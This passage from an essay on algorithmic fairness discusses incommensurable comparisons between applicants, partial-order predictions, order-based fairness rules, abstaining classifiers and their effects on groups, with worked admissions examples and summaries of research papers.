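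In 2026, Olson and colleagues dispensed with the numerical answers and used only the three-way questions to estimate a distance for every pair. According to their model, the chance that an expert finds i more similar to k than to j is

exp(d(i, j)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)).

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert picks each one 50% of the time. If their squared distances from i differ by 1, the expert picks the nearer one 73% of the time.

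In this model, experts who answer at random because they cannot compare two people look just like experts who find them equally similar. Fleisher's argument inferred equal distances from Alice based on the committee's indecision, and the same inference is automatically built into the statistical method here.

Olson and colleagues tested whether their method could recover a randomly generated metric from simulated answers based on it. One set of tests, with 120 artificial people, used about 840,000 answers, covering half of all possible questions. They then trained classifiers to be fair according to the estimated metric. On five data sets, the classifiers' fairness scores under the estimated and true metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%. These are good results, but every simulated expert had a metric to begin with.

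Real experts might answer like Fleisher's committee. Suppose they split evenly on whether Alice is more similar to Bridget or to Claire, and split evenly again after Claire's score improves, but 90% say Alice is more similar to the improved Claire than to the original. No set of distances can produce all three results. If each question comes up equally often, the best-fitting distances put Bridget closer to Alice than the original Claire but farther away than the improved Claire. With these distances, 64% of experts would be expected to say the improved Claire is more similar to Alice than Bridget is, and 64% to say Bridget is more similar than the original Claire, although the experts split evenly on both questions. Only 76% would be expected to say the improved Claire is more similar to Alice than the original is, compared with the 90% who said so.

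## What would a prediction in the form of a partial order look like?

A fairness rule can leave Bridget and Claire unconstrained, but a classifier that scores them both still ranks one above the other. To avoid this, the prediction has to take another form, such as a partial order that places the improved Claire above the original Claire and leaves Bridget unranked against both.

### From Fleisher's suggestion to Räz's

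In a single paragraph in 2021, Fleisher suggested replacing the similarity metric with a partial order of people by similarity, as a possible reply to the incommensurability objection. Fleisher called this promising but saw three difficulties. A partial order would constrain treatment less than a metric does, and it would not show how large the differences between people are. It would also have to rank Bridget, Claire and the improved Claire as tied, although Claire's application had clearly improved.

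Fleisher applied incommensurability to the comparison between people that goes into the fairness rule, while Räz applied it to the classifier's predictions. In a 2022 preprint, Räz asks how someone with unlimited resources would construct a fair predictor, and calls the result "Leibniz fairness", after the philosopher who held that this is the best of all possible worlds. For each person in a finite group, someone would decide how likely each prediction should be, considering the person's features, group membership and perhaps merit. The predictions could be real numbers, or they could have less structure, such as a partial order, to allow for incommensurability. The predictor could also sometimes abstain.

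Leibniz fairness fixes every prediction, so a manipulator has nothing to change. But nobody can use it to test an existing classifier, and it gives no guidance on new applicants. If one more person applies, every prediction has to be worked out again, because the new applicant may affect how the others should be treated. Räz offers it as an ideal to approximate and gives no example of a partial-order prediction. The 2024 journal version drops both Leibniz fairness and partial orders. In that version, Räz says only that a weaker formal condition may suit incommensurable predictions, and that fairness may sometimes require a classifier to preserve order.

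### Folding the scores

Räz's concern with order comes from a way of manipulating scores that the Lipschitz condition cannot detect. A "folding map" changes the scores around an interval from a to b as follows:

- A score x below a stays the same.
- A score x between a and b becomes 2a − x.
- A score x above b becomes x − 2(b − a).

This is like folding a strip of paper at a and again at b, which can bring two marks on the strip closer together but can't move them further apart.

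Suppose three applicants have scores of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, and the college folds the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. The scores become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.40, so the applicant who was last is now first. Yet the gaps between pairs of scores have gone from 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. None has grown, so if the old scores satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the new ones do too.

A fold can target a group. If ten members of one group and four of another have scores in the interval, and nobody else has a score near it, the fold reverses 45 pairs within the first group and only 6 within the second. The college would then prefer the weaker members of the first group to the stronger ones, much like the firm that deliberately interviews unqualified minority applicants.

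A rule that protects order would catch this but miss other manipulations. Räz points out that checking the order cannot reveal a change that shrinks the gaps between people's scores but keeps their order.

### Five applicants and a range of weights

The folding example assumes that the applicants have a correct total order. To see what a partial order would look like, suppose that a college judges applicants on two criteria, community and achievement, each scored from 0 to 1. It believes that community should count for between 30% and 70% of the total but has no more exact view. Besides Bridget (B), Claire (C) and the improved Claire (C+), there is an outstanding applicant, E, and a weak one, D. The numbers are only an illustration:

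| Applicant | Community | Achievement | Total if community counts 30% | Total if community counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| C+ | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.654 | 0.566 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.640 | 0.560 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.330 | 0.370 |

The college ranks one applicant above another only if the first has the higher total under every weight in the range. Each total changes linearly with the weight, so the college only needs to check the two ends of the range.

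E is above everyone else and D is below everyone else. C+ is above C whether community counts 30% or 70%. Bridget is behind both C and C+ at 30% but ahead of both at 70%, so she is unranked against each of them. The prediction therefore ranks eight of the ten pairs.

Claire's better test score doesn't settle the choice, because it only raises the weight at which she and Bridget have equal totals from 50% to about 51.6%, which is still well inside the range.

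A partial order can leave people unranked relative to each other without tying them, so Fleisher's worry that the three would have to be tied does not apply here, though it would apply to a ranking in bands.

Two people can be unranked even if it is clear how different they are. Suppose the college measures difference by the weighted sum of the gaps on the two criteria. Bridget and Claire are 0.3 apart on each criterion, so with a community weight of w their distance is

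0.3w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3.

The distance is the same under every weight, but which applicant is better depends on the weight. Bridget is better than D under every weight, but the distance between them ranges from 0.19 to 0.31. A college may therefore know how far apart two people are without being able to rank them, or know who is better without knowing the exact distance.

### Learning to leave pairs unranked

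A college could write down its criteria and weights, but most classifiers learn from past data. In 2010, Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues, in *Predicting Partial Orders*, showed how to make any ranking method leave some pairs unranked:

1. Draw several random samples from the data, with repetition, and train a model on each.
2. Have every model rank all the applicants. For each pair, record the share of models that place a above b.
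3. Keep each ranking whose share reaches a threshold, and add any that follow from those kept by transitivity.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which nobody ends up above themselves.

The last step is needed because majorities can form a cycle. If three models give the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two-thirds of them place a above b, two-thirds place b above c, and two-thirds place c above a. The threshold must then be higher than two-thirds. Because the same threshold applies to every pair, one cycle can also leave two applicants outside it unranked relative to each other.

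Choosing the lowest threshold ranks as many pairs as possible, which suits missing information better than hard choices. Suppose that four of ten models give the order B, C+, C, one gives C+, B, C, and five give C+, C, B. The models split evenly between Bridget and the original Claire, so the lowest workable threshold is 0.6. Six models place C+ above Bridget, so the method ranks her below C+ but leaves her unranked against C. The small improvement from C to C+ is therefore enough to settle the choice. At a threshold of 0.7, Bridget is unranked against both, as in the five-applicant example. A threshold of 1 would require all the models to agree, just as the college's rule requires the same result under every weight. Cheng and colleagues allow higher thresholds but warn that requiring full agreement would leave most pairs unranked.

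They evaluate the output with two measures. Let R be the number of pairs that the model ranks correctly and W the number that it ranks wrongly:

correctness = (R − W) / (R + W)

completeness = (R + W) / (number of pairs that have a true ranking)

Correctness runs from −1, if every ranking the model makes is wrong, to 1, if every one is right. If all ten pairs of five applicants have a true ranking, a model that ranks seven correctly and one wrongly, and leaves two unranked, has a correctness of 0.75 and a completeness of 0.8.

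In tests on 16 data sets, with ten models for each, leaving pairs unranked never reduced average correctness. On German credit records, average correctness rose from 0.568 to 0.610, while the method ranked 74% of the pairs of one good and one bad credit risk. The largest gain was on sonar signals, from 0.575 to 0.684, but the method ranked only 57.5% of those pairs. On a data set about mushrooms, correctness was already perfect, and the method still left 19% of the pairs unranked.

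These gaps reflect doubt about the right order, which more data can remove. Suppose past committees always counted community as 60% of the total. With enough records, all ten models would learn this and place Bridget above Claire, even if the college now accepts any weight from 30% to 70%.

The measures also rest on the assumption that the gaps are a shortcoming. If the five-applicant order is the truth, only eight pairs have a true ranking. An ordinary scoring model that ranks all ten pairs and gets those eight right receives a perfect 1 on both measures, even though it also ranks Bridget against each Claire, where no true ranking exists. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they essentially assumed a total order as the target, and that a target with real gaps would need different learning algorithms.

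### Newer methods

Several later methods also treat an unranked pair as a doubtful one. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained model. The user sets the share of pairs that the method must rank, say 80%, and it withholds the 20% with the highest estimated risk of error. On four data sets of search results, the best versions became more accurate as they withheld more pairs. The withheld pairs are meant to go to a human expert, and Ferrara and colleagues say they implicitly assume that the expert can rank them correctly. That assumption fails if Bridget and Claire are incomparable, because no ranking of the two is correct.

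This method can also assign the most confidence to the wrong pairs, because it bases confidence on the gap between two people's scores. If the trained model gives community a weight of 70%, Bridget leads each Claire by more than 0.11, but C+ leads C by only 0.006. The method would then assign more confidence to Bridget being better than either Claire than to C+ being better than C, which is the reverse of the college's view.

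Other methods build partial orders from people's votes. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) assumes that some pairs are intrinsically ambiguous and, unlike Cheng and colleagues' method, does not need a degree of preference for every pair in advance. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) removes circles of votes, which it treats as uninformative, and derives a unique partial order from the rest. The smallest such circle is two opposite votes on the same pair. If a panel splits evenly over Bridget and Claire, and no other votes affect how they compare, the pair remains unranked. But a six-to-four split leaves two votes, enough to rank them.

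The method in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what Räz had in mind. It assumes that a judge may regard two items as "not equal but actually having no order". The model gives each item several hidden scores and ranks one item above another only if it scores higher on all of them. The five-applicant order has this form, with each applicant's totals at the two ends of the range as the scores.

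The data are ranked lists in which judges must place every item. A judge whose preferences match the five-applicant order would put E first and D last, with B, C+ and C between them in one of three orders: B, C+, C; C+, B, C; or C+, C, B. The three resulting rankings are the linear extensions of the partial order. In the simplest version of the model, the judge gives each ranking a third of the time.

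No model with a single score per applicant produces this pattern. In the lists, C+ is above Bridget two times out of three, and Bridget is above C two times out of three. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model that turns scores into random rankings, these two-to-one odds multiply to four to one, so C should be above C+ in a fifth of the lists. This judge never ranks C above C+. A statistician with enough lists could therefore detect insensitivity to sweetening.

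The method's accuracy depends on the kind of data. In simulations with ten items, 34% of the rankings it inferred were right on average when judges compared two items at a time, against 81% when they ranked all ten. This is a drawback for fairness, where researchers often ask about pairs because people find longer lists difficult. Li and colleagues also applied the method to answers from 46 listeners who compared twelve sounds. About 80% of the listeners had given circular answers, and the partial-order model predicted the answers better than models that assume total orders. In another test, the method was used to work out which steps in setting up cloud servers must come before others. With enough varied examples, it recovered the known order exactly in five of six cases.

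Two items that a learned order leaves unranked may still be comparable. A judge who knows too little about Bridget and Claire might also list Bridget first on some occasions and Claire first on others. Li and colleagues add that even when the true order is total, a partial order can fit the data better because it is simpler.

The format of the question affects how a language model compares items. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial orders of items and asked about particular pairs. When it could answer freely, a version of Claude 4.5 often ranked pairs that the order left unranked. Adding an explicit "unknown" option made its answers on those pairs almost perfect, but also made it less likely to give definite answers on pairs that did have a ranking.

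### A fairness rule based on order

A partial order of applicants needs its own fairness rule, because the Lipschitz condition compares distances, which a partial order doesn't provide. The 2019 paper *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* replaced the metric with an ordering to prevent people from receiving worse outcomes than others who had performed less well. It suggested asking experts which individuals should receive higher outcomes.

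Ben-David and colleagues state a rule of this kind in general form. They start with an order of people, which may be partial, and an order of decisions. A classifier f is unfair if there are two people x and x′ such that

x is below x′, but f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Unlike a violation of the Lipschitz condition, a violation of this rule shows which of the two the classifier mistreated: x′. The rule doesn't constrain unranked pairs, so Bridget's score may be above or below that of either Claire.

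Because of the sign ≤, treating a ranked pair equally counts as a violation, so no yes-or-no decision can be fair to three people in a chain. D is below C and C is below C+, so the rule requires f(D) < f(C) < f(C+). A yes-or-no decision has only two values, so at least two of the three people must receive the same one.

The number of different outcomes must be at least the number of people in the longest chain. Here the longest chain is D, C, C+, E, so the college needs at least four outcomes. It could use admission chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with Bridget at 0.4 or 0.6. But the college must eventually admit or reject each applicant, and those final decisions will break the rule again.

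A weaker rule would count only reversals as unfair, as Jung and colleagues' "at least as well" constraints do. This seems better for final decisions, because C+ has no obvious complaint if the college admits both her and C. Eight of the 32 ways to admit or reject the five applicants satisfy the rule. For example, the college may admit E and Bridget, or E and C+, but not E and C. It may also reject everyone, which the Lipschitz condition allows too.

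For scores, the strict version has the advantage of ruling out a manipulation that the weaker rule permits. Räz describes this manipulation, which gives everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.5 the same score of 0.4 and so harms a group with many members in that interval.

Both versions allow ordinary scores, so the classifier can still rank Bridget against Claire. If a rule also required applicants who are unranked relative to each other to stay that way in the prediction, the classifier could not give each applicant a single score. It could satisfy the rule by reporting two totals for each applicant, one for each end of the range of weights.

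### Weaker limits and a choice of weights

Fleisher's other two difficulties remain. An order-based rule doesn't limit the size of a difference in treatment. The college could give C+ a 0.89 chance of admission and C only 0.10, and cite a twenty-point difference on a test as the reason. A metric that placed the two Claires 0.02 apart would forbid this. Under an order-based rule, the college could also put Bridget just above D or just below E.

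The college can restore some limits without choosing an exact weight. Like an auditor whose judgement is vague, it could object to a gap between two people's chances only if the gap exceeds the largest distance that any weight in the range gives them. The limit would be 0.3 for Bridget and Claire, 0.31 for Bridget and D, and 0.014 for the two Claires. These largest distances obey the triangle inequality, so the result is again the Lipschitz condition with a number for every pair, but each number is only an upper limit. Räz mentions in a preprint that one could preserve order as well as metric structure, but objects that such repairs have to be made case by case.

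Both the order and these limits depend on the range of weights, which is a value judgement. The order is less sensitive to that judgement than a ranking based on a single weight is. Any range that begins below 50% and ends between 52% and 99% gives the same order of the five applicants. But if the college decided that community should count for at least 52%, Bridget would be above both Claires.

The choice of criteria also matters, especially if a college refuses to weigh them and ranks one person above another only when the first is better on every criterion. If the criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, this rule would rank half of all pairs with two criteria, one in eight with four, and one in 512 with ten. A designer who wanted more discretion could keep adding criteria until hardly any pairs were ranked. Räz notes a similar weakness in the Lipschitz condition, where a designer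 whose data are detailed enough to tell everyone apart can set every two people at the maximum distance.

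## When should a classifier abstain instead of ranking?

A classifier can also avoid ranking Bridget against Claire by giving no answer. Räz mentioned abstention alongside partial orders but did not develop the idea. Computer scientists have studied abstention since at least 1970, but as a way to reduce mistakes. The classifier makes a prediction when it is likely to be right and leaves the other cases to people. A method designed to detect likely mistakes may miss the comparisons that incommensurable values leave open.

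### The reject option

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe the standard design, known as the reject option. An ordinary classifier h makes a prediction about a person x, and a second function, v, gives the confidence in that prediction. The output is

h(x) if v(x) ≥ τ, and "abstain" otherwise,

where τ is a threshold. Confidence is usually the probability that the model assigns to the outcome it predicts. An admission score of 0.9 and one of 0.1 therefore both have a confidence of 0.9, and the lowest possible confidence is 0.5.

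Coverage is the share of people who receive a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.95 for 60 of 100 applicants and 0.6 for the other 40, and that these figures are accurate. If it predicts for everyone, it will make on average 3 errors among the 60 and 16 among the 40, an error rate of 19%. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, it predicts only for the 60, so coverage falls to 60% and the expected error rate to 5%.

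A designer can set the threshold by deciding what coverage the organisation needs, or by assigning losses to mistakes and abstentions, an approach that goes back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should predict only when the chance of a mistake is at most 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8.

Lenders and colleagues raised one classifier's accuracy on American income records from 81% to 87% by withholding the least confident fifth of its predictions. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much to withhold. According to *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for methods that estimate uncertainty, a model can score perfectly by making almost no predictions.

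### Three grounds for abstaining

The most familiar ground for abstaining is too little evidence. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare a group of three people with a group of a hundred, where nobody in either group has the trait that a classifier predicts. The observed rate is 0% both times, but only the larger group gives good reason to think that the trait is rare. If K of N people have the trait, they estimate the true rate as

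(K + 1) / (N + 2).

This gives 20% for the group of three and about 1% for the group of a hundred.

A classifier can also have plenty of evidence and still have no good basis for a prediction. O'Neill and Costello imagine 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the trait. Making the same prediction for everyone would be wrong for half of them, and more records with the same split would not help. In the COMPAS data they found 126 defendants with the same recorded characteristics, 45% of whom reoffended within two years. Three standard classifiers predicted that none of them would. O'Neill and Costello's own classifier abstains on groups like this. Such groups made up 9.6% of the people in the COMPAS data, 11.3% in a set of bank marketing records and 50.4% in Adult, a widely used set of income records. New variables could still help distinguish the people within a group,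 because each person either has the predicted trait or does not.

A classifier may also abstain because equally good models disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained the same kind of model 101 times, each time on a different random sample of the same data. A developer would have no reason to prefer one of these models to another, yet they often gave the same person different predictions. Cooper and colleagues measure the agreement about a person by "self-consistency", the chance that two models picked at random make the same prediction. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, out of B in total, it equals

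1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Their method takes the majority's prediction if self-consistency is at least 0.75 and otherwise abstains. With 101 models, it abstains whenever 15 or more disagree with the majority. When the models were random forests trained on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so the choice of model made their prediction close to a coin toss.

Finally, the values may not settle the comparison. A college may have complete records for Bridget and Claire, and every model it trains may rank them the same way. Any ranking by overall merit would still apply an exchange rate between volunteering and science prizes that the college doesn't accept. A developer can deal with thin evidence by collecting more records or new variables, and with disagreement between models by combining them, but neither step supplies an exchange rate.

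### Why confidence misses incommensurable values

Confidence scores measure how predictable an outcome is. They rise as records accumulate and models come to agree, so they are a reasonable guide to thin evidence and disagreement. But a committee's choice can be predictable even when its values don't determine it.

Suppose that past committees had to pick one candidate from each pair. When a volunteer and a young scientist had otherwise equal records, they picked the scientist nine times out of ten, perhaps from habit. After ten such choices, O'Neill and Costello's formula puts the chance that the next committee picks the scientist at 10/12, or 83%. After a thousand choices with the same nine-to-one split, the chance is 901/1,002, or 90%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.85 would therefore abstain on Bridget, the volunteer, and Claire, the scientist, after ten choices, but rank Claire higher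 after a thousand. The additional records make the committees' pattern clearer, but they contain no reason to think that Claire is the better candidate.

Retraining the model does not expose the problem either, because with a habit this strong, nearly all of 101 retrained models would put Claire first. Cooper and colleagues point out that a training method can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong about the recorded outcomes. For Bridget and Claire, even the recorded outcome is a problem, because it is a choice somebody was forced to make.

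If past committees had instead split evenly, confidence would be near 0.5 and the classifier would abstain, withholding a ranking that the college cannot justify. But it would also abstain for two exactly equal candidates, or for a pair where half the members firmly preferred one candidate and half firmly preferred the other. Low confidence can therefore occur when values are incommensurable, but it does not show that they are.

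Some classifiers return a prediction set, which lists every outcome that the data do not rule out at a chosen error rate. A set that contains both "Bridget is better" and "Claire is better" works like an abstention. Such sets are usually guaranteed to contain the true outcome a given share of the time, say 90%. If neither candidate is better, neither answer is true, so there is no true outcome for the set to contain. If the records contain only forced choices, the guarantee applies to the committee's next choice, and in the example the set might contain only Claire.

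Language models don't reliably abstain when people would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models and people moral dilemmas with the option of flipping a coin to express indecision. The models chose this option far less often than the people did, however the question defined indecision.

### How could a classifier learn that a pair is unrankable?

The simplest way to find pairs that people cannot compare is to let them say so. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) report that people are often indecisive, especially about moral decisions, and for several reasons. They drew on philosophy, psychology and economics to build mathematical models of indecision, for choices with and without an "undecided" option. Because the reasons differ, a single "undecided" button would record equality, ignorance and conflict between values as the same answer.

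*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference, which shows where a decision rule can be flexible, from conflict, which shows where a choice is morally difficult. The paper cites interviews and earlier studies suggesting that people may experience indecision when they compare pairs and be able to report it. An admissions office could therefore offer the answers "equally good", "I need to know more" and "I know enough but cannot compare them".

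People may misjudge their own reasons, so the office could improve one candidate slightly and ask again. Suppose an arbiter called Bridget and Claire equal. If the arbiter now prefers the improved Claire to Bridget, the first answer was probably right. If the arbiter is still undecided between them but agrees that the improved Claire is better than the original, the answers show insensitivity to sweetening.

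An arbiter who knows too little would answer the same way, so the office should also supply any facts the arbiter asks for and repeat the question. If the arbiter still can't decide after a small improvement to one option and with all the requested facts, that is good evidence that the values don't settle the matter, although it doesn't refute Regan's view that a hidden ranking exists. One arbiter would not be enough, because most people in Messerli and Reuter's survey of hard career choices did not give the full pattern of answers.

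With enough answers of this kind, a classifier can learn to predict "cannot compare". It might estimate that 90% of well-informed arbiters would be unable to compare a certain volunteer with a certain scientist, and therefore not rank them. Here the classifier abstains because its confidence is high, the opposite of the ordinary reject option. It would still need a confidence threshold for pairs unlike any the arbiters had seen. It should record the two kinds of abstention separately, because more data could remove those caused by low confidence but would only make the classifier more certain that the other pairs cannot be compared.

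### Abstention as an outcome under the Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness doesn't need a new rule to cover abstention. Dwork and colleagues allow any set of outcomes, so a college can use three: admit, reject and abstain. Suppose that one applicant's chances of these are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another's are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The statistical distance between them is

D = ½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.1| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3.

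The classifier may treat the two this way only if the similarity metric places them at least 0.3 apart.

Similar people must therefore face similar chances of abstention. Each applicant's outcome probabilities add up to 1, so if one applicant has higher probabilities than another for some outcomes, they must have lower probabilities for others by the same total. That total is D, so the probability of any single outcome can differ by at most D. For Fleisher's two applicants who are 0.01 apart, if the classifier abstains on one with probability 20%, it must abstain on the other with probability between 19% and 21%.

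An ordinary confidence threshold breaks this rule. With a threshold of 0.8, a classifier might admit one applicant with 0.801 confidence and abstain on another with 0.799. Their outcomes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so D is 1, however alike the applicants are. The college could instead make the chance of abstention change gradually with confidence. But if the distance between two people equals the difference in the classifier's confidence about them, that chance can vary by at most 50 percentage points between the hardest case and the easiest, because confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. The classifier would then have to predict in some cases where its confidence is low, or abstain in some where it is high.

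Statistical distance also treats abstention as being as far from admission as rejection is, though an applicant waiting for a human decision might disagree. If the college counted abstention as halfway between admission and rejection, the two applicants in the example would be only 0.15 apart, but "halfway" is another value judgement. The condition covers only what the classifier does, so a reviewer could still treat two similar people very differently after the classifier abstains on both.

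Most abstaining classifiers withhold predictions about individual people, whereas incomparability concerns pairs. In the earlier example with five applicants, the only unranked pairs were Bridget with each of the two Claires. The college could avoid both by abstaining on Bridget, but it would also lose two clear rankings, since Bridget is below the outstanding applicant and above the weak one. Abstaining on both Claires instead would lose five clear rankings. A method designed to rank as many pairs as possible would therefore withhold Bridget's prediction, because the pool contains two scientists like Claire and only one volunteer. People with an unusual kind of merit would tend to wait for a decision more often than others.

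The Lipschitz condition could limit this by requiring similar chances of abstention for Bridget and Claire. But applying the condition would require a distance between them, which the college could not justify, so abstention does not answer Fleisher's objection to the metric.

### Whom do abstaining classifiers leave without a prediction?

The systems in the following experiments abstain because a prediction is uncertain or looks biased. None abstains because values fail to settle a comparison, so the experiments are only indirect evidence for Räz's proposal. The experiments also compare groups, whereas the Lipschitz condition concerns pairs of similar people. They are useful here mainly for showing how a neutral-looking rule for abstaining can affect people unequally.

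Cooper and colleagues report that abstention rates rarely differed between groups across their data sets. With random forests, their method abstained on 53.9% of non-white and 53.6% of white defendants in the COMPAS data, but on 28.4% of men and only 11.2% of women in the Adult income data. They argue that it may be better to abstain more on one group than to make arbitrary predictions about it. The Adult cases on which the method abstained were harder to predict, with an error rate of nearly 40% compared with 8% for the rest. In a second version of the method, each of the 101 models was itself a combination of many models. This reduced abstention to 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women, but the error rate on the remaining predictions rose to 14%.

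Equal abstention rates don't guarantee that the remaining predictions are balanced between groups. On COMPAS, single random forests predicted reoffending for an average of 48.0% of non-white and 35.0% of white defendants. Among defendants for whom the abstaining method made a prediction, the figures were 45.6% and 21.3%. The gap grew from 13 percentage points to 24, even though the abstaining method was more accurate for both groups.

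O'Neill and Costello expect classifiers with confidence thresholds to abstain most often on small subgroups, where minorities are concentrated. When they sorted the people in the Adult data into groups with identical records, 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. They designed their classifier to draw on evidence from larger, overlapping groups in such cases, so that it does not abstain just because a group is small.

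*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied systems that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions and withhold about a fifth of their predictions. Abstention rates varied little by gender, from 19% to 22%, but rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not call this unfair, because older pupils probably face harder questions. That defence seems sound for predicting test answers, where difficulty has a clear meaning. It would be weaker for a college that abstained more often on applicants who had volunteered because its records described volunteering poorly.

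### When abstention makes predictions less fair

Abstention can harm a group even if its members receive plenty of predictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests models on five image and text datasets in which they rely on misleading clues. For example, a model may detect fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray by looking for the tubes that doctors use to treat it. The model then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

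Jones and colleagues found that average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst group rose less or fell. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. Abstention removes the least confident predictions, which helps only if the wrong predictions are among them, and in the worst groups many predictions were wrong but confident. Abstention improved accuracy for every group when the models were first trained to be about equally accurate across groups, but that training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

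*FairlyUncertain* reached a similar conclusion with standard fairness measures. Abstaining reduced errors but did not balance predictions between groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained did best on five of the six measures.

Lenders and colleagues therefore built a classifier that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair, called IFAC (Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier). It works in several steps:

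1. It searches past predictions for groups at risk, such as black women in their thirties who work in management and for whom the model predicts low income more often than for others of the same age and occupation.
2. For each person in such a group, it finds the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people who are not white men. If high incomes are more common among the white men by over 30 percentage points, it labels the prediction unfair.
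3. It withholds unfair predictions that are confident and fair ones that are not. If a prediction is both unfair and unconfident, IFAC reverses it.

The test used random forests on American income records and let the classifiers withhold about a fifth of their predictions. Abstaining on uncertainty alone raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, but it widened the gap between groups in the false negative rate, the share of high earners whom the model labels as low earners. That rate was 40 percentage points higher for black women than for white men. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 20 points and accuracy was 80%. The improvement was smaller on criminal records from Wisconsin.

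IFAC gives reviewers the reasons for each suspicion. In one example, it flagged two women for the same reason, but many of the white men it had matched with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours. A reviewer might keep the first woman's prediction and overturn the second's. These reasons are useful, but finding the "most similar" white men requires a distance function, which an expert must choose or an algorithm must learn. IFAC therefore depends on the kind of similarity measure that Fleisher says cannot exist for many tasks. However, it uses these distances only to find close neighbours, which is less demanding than measuring the distance between every pair accurately.

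### Fairness constraints on abstention

Designers can also build limits on abstention into the method. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) derived the most accurate classifier that stays within given limits on unfairness and abstention. Their method adjusts the scores of any existing classifier and doesn't need new records of people's true outcomes.

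*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (2024) also requires that no group's accuracy fall below its level without abstention. Its method, FAN, first uses past data with known outcomes to calculate which people it is best to abstain on. It then trains a second model to imitate those decisions for new people. FAN may also reverse some predictions, because abstention alone often cannot meet all the requirements. The paper reports smaller differences between groups than existing methods at similar abstention rates, with no loss of accuracy.

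Its mathematical results show which group abstention affects. Suppose that the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and that the original classifier misclassifies 10% of each group. If the college wants the shares it selects from the two groups to be within 5 points of each other, without reducing accuracy for either, it must abstain on at least 5.6% of the more qualified group but need not abstain on anyone in the other. If it tolerates a difference of 10 points, it need not abstain at all. The paper also considers requiring similar abstention rates across groups, which leads to more errors overall.

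Using abstention to meet a group rule can conflict with individual fairness. Two applicants with equal records but from different groups might have different chances of receiving any prediction, solely to balance the group totals. If the distance between them is zero under the metric, the Lipschitz condition requires those chances to be equal. A college that uses abstention this way also has to check how it affects pairs of similar applicants.

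### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

Unequal abstention may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothetical loan and sentencing decisions to analyse the question under United Kingdom law. There, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender might withhold any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is the same for everyone, but predictions for people from groups with sparse credit histories may exceed it more often. Those applicants would then wait longer and depend on the judgement of individual loan officers.

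Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show reviewers every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. This keeps everyone in the same process and preserves any information in the prediction. They concede that this approach may not improve decisions, since people often rely too much on a model's advice. They also cite evidence that most lenders' decisions to overrule a model are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged.

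Their argument is strongest when there is little evidence, because even a doubtful forecast of whether someone will repay a loan can be better than none. It does not apply to Bridget and Claire. If neither is the better candidate, a flagged ranking that puts Claire first gives the reviewer no information about who deserves the place but may still influence the decision.

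## How should places be given to people who remain unranked?

A college with two places has to fill both, even if its model doesn't rank every pair of applicants. Among the five applicants in the earlier example, E outranks everyone else and takes the first place. Everyone else outranks D, so D has no claim to the second. That leaves Bridget (B), the improved Claire (C+) and the original Claire (C), with the two Claires treated here as different people. C+ outranks C, and B is unranked against both. To fill the second place, the college could draw lots, apply a further criterion, leave the decision to a committee or commit itself to one of its values.

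### Three ways of drawing lots

The simplest lottery gives equal chances to the remaining applicants whom no other remaining applicant outranks. These are B and C+, so each has a chance of one half.

A different lottery completes the ranking at random. The partial order has three linear extensions, in which B comes before, between or after the two Claires. If the college picks one of the three at random and admits the top two, B gets the second place one time in three and C+ two times in three.

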